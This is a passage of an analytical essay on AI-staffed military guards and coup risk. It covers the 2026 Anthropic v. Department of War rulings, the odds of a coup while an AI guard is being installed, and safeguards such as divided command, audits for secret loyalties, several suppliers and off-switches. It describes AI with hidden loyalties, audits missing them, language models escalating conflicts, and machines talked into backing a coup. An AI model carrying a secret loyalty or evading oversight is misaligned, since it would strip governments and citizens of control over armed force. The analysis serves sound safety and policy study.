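A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. The majority pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

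The appeals judges rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. They also held that weighing such risks was a matter for the president and the secretary of war (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026). The petition seems to have still been pending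 in early December. Lin had struck down one designation, but the other remained in force.

The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws, but Lin also emphasised that Anthropic could not reach its models after delivery, while the appeals court emphasised what the company had put into them beforehand. A ruler would have to worry about both the supplier's later access and its earlier influence. If he ran the AI on his own computers, the supplier could not easily switch it off, but he still might not know what its training had built into it.

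Anthropic's restrictions were public, and neither court found that it had hidden a loyalty in Claude. The Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, not a force loyal to one person. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence about AI guards, but it shows that a state may find it hard to trust AI that someone else has trained.

Changing suppliers can also take months. In March the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A ruler who began to distrust his guard's supplier during a crisis might not have that long.

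### The interval before the guard is ready

Officers would probably learn of an AI guard before it was ready, because the ruler would first have to buy, test and station the machines. They might use that time to attempt a coup. De Bruin found more coup attempts in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight, but those were human forces, and nobody has studied this period for AI ones. Officers might fear an AI guard even more than a militia, which competes for the army's money and standing, because machines could take over their jobs.

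In the earlier invented example, officers valued taking power at 10 and a failed coup at −12. A coup with a chance *q* of success is worth 22*q* − 12 to them. If they expect a human guard to lower their position to −4, they prefer a coup if *q* is above 8/22, or about 36%. If they expect an AI guard to lower it to −8, they prefer a coup if *q* is above 4/22, or about 18%. Officers expecting an AI guard would therefore accept worse odds, and the ruler would be in danger for longer while the machines were arriving.

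The ruler could promise the officers generous pensions, but once the machines were ready he would no longer need their goodwill and could stop paying. This is the commitment problem in reverse, because the ruler cannot make a believable promise to the army.

The interval might not be so dangerous. De Bruin found no significant effect for new presidential guards, and a ruler could add machines to an existing guard a few at a time, so that officers never saw an obvious moment to strike. Forethought imagines AI that could design and build weapons so quickly, and with so few people, that a leader could raise a force in secret. With 2026 technology, that leader would still need many people, some of whom might side with the officers.

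### Safeguards for constitutional states

A constitutional state needs military AI that will defend the government without helping its leader overturn the constitution. Forethought proposes that such AI should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that no one person should direct enough of it to seize power. It also recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent suppliers and that auditors check the systems for secret loyalties.

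Dividing command is the most familiar of these measures. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so a general would still need human subordinates to move a large force. Alternatively, using a large group of machines could require approval from several people, and a court could be able to veto unlawful orders. Requiring several approvals makes misuse harder but paralysis more likely, as it would for a ruler who chose three confidants to give them. But a constitutional state can choose officials who do not all owe their posts to one person.

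Audits are less certain to work. Fujimoto and Benz write that inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They know of no comparable physical test for AI. Auditors would have to study the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code its developers used to train it.

The value of a clean audit depends on how good the auditors are. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a secret loyalty, and that auditors find 80% of such loyalties and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a secret loyalty is

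(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

If the developer is so far ahead that the auditors find only 20%, the chance is still about 4%. Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model right after training. A changed fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but the check cannot detect a loyalty already present when the fingerprint was recorded.

### Several suppliers as counterbalancing

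Buying from several suppliers amounts to counterbalancing among machines. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of a state's armed machines, and plotters need two thirds of them to seize power. Each supplier has a 5% chance of having compromised its own machines, independently of the others. Even if any two compromised suppliers would work together, the chance that plotters control enough machines is

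3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 5% for a single supplier. But the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The state would be less likely to fall to a coup and more likely to see its machines fight one another.

The benefit disappears if the suppliers are not really independent. Forethought notes that several manufacturers might all use AI from the same developer to design their weapons. A secret loyalty in that AI could then affect all of their weapons, and the risk would return to about 5%. Forethought also acknowledges that a single AI project might protect its models better against foreign theft.

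Machines would avoid some of the rivalry between human forces, because they would not resent another force's budget or fear being disbanded if their side lost. Designers could therefore build them to stop fighting when a lawful authority ordered it.

The suppliers and officers behind an AI guard would still be rivals. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of its designation. A supplier with that much at stake has good reason to undermine a competitor. An officer whose machines are about to be retired may also resist, as the commander of a human guard might.

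Escalation would remain a danger too. In an experiment described by Fujimoto and Benz, five language models playing national decision-makers all tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Two fleets guarding the same capital might each mistake the other's movements for an attack, as the army and the RSF may have done in Khartoum in 2023, and might start shooting before anyone could intervene. Counterbalancing among machines would probably remove resentment from the ranks but not from the companies and command posts, and it could make accidental fighting start faster.

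### Should a weapon judge its orders?

Developers have so far built military AI to follow instructions, leaving human operators responsible for keeping its use legal. Officers have good reasons to keep it that way. A weapon designed to reject unlawful orders might wrongly reject a lawful one during a battle, or an enemy might trick it into doing so. The company that wrote its rules would also gain influence over military decisions, which is what Hegseth objected to when he complained about a veto.

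Legal judgement is hardest in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a parliament may each claim the law is on their side. Forethought acknowledges this difficulty and adds that a leader could use AI to write justifications that persuade the machines to support a coup.

One reply is that armies already expect soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders and can still fight wars. The machines also wouldn't have to judge every order. Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic revolt to human soldiers. The rule would not slow a war abroad. If the machines wrongly refused an order at home, officers could send human soldiers instead, provided the state had kept enough soldiers.

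Even this rule needs interpretation, because a president might describe protesters as foreign invaders. If the machines followed the intentions of the people who wrote the rule, those people would gain hidden power. If they deferred to a committee, the committee could use them to stage a coup. If they interpreted the text themselves, they might act on a loophole. Forethought recommends testing them on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before deployment. That would catch many errors, but a real crisis could still be one nobody had imagined.

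Forethought also proposes an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. It would help against machines that attempted a coup, but plotters who got hold of it could disarm a loyal force.

The reply is strongest for coups at home, where a few minutes' delay usually does less harm than in battle and obeying could do permanent harm. It is weaker when applied to a general duty to judge whether every military order is legal.

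### Which limits a ruler would accept

A ruler who wants an AI guard would welcome some of these safeguards. An audit might uncover a developer's secret loyalty, and a second supplier would protect him from the first. But he would still have to trust the auditors, who would learn a lot about how his guard worked.

A ruler would reject safeguards that also limit him. An AI guard that followed the law might refuse an order to close parliament. Officers who each controlled a group of machines could hold them back, as Egypt's generals held back their soldiers in 2011. If the ruler allowed either safeguard, he would again depend on a force that could refuse his orders.

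Forethought's safeguards are meant for democracies, where other institutions might defend the safeguards. Forethought argues that even imperfect limits would help, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It also notes that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own.

The Anthropic dispute shows how little protection a contract may give. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. A ruler with several suppliers could likewise pick the one that set the fewest conditions. Competition among suppliers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it can make open limits easier to escape unless the law imposes the same limits on every supplier.
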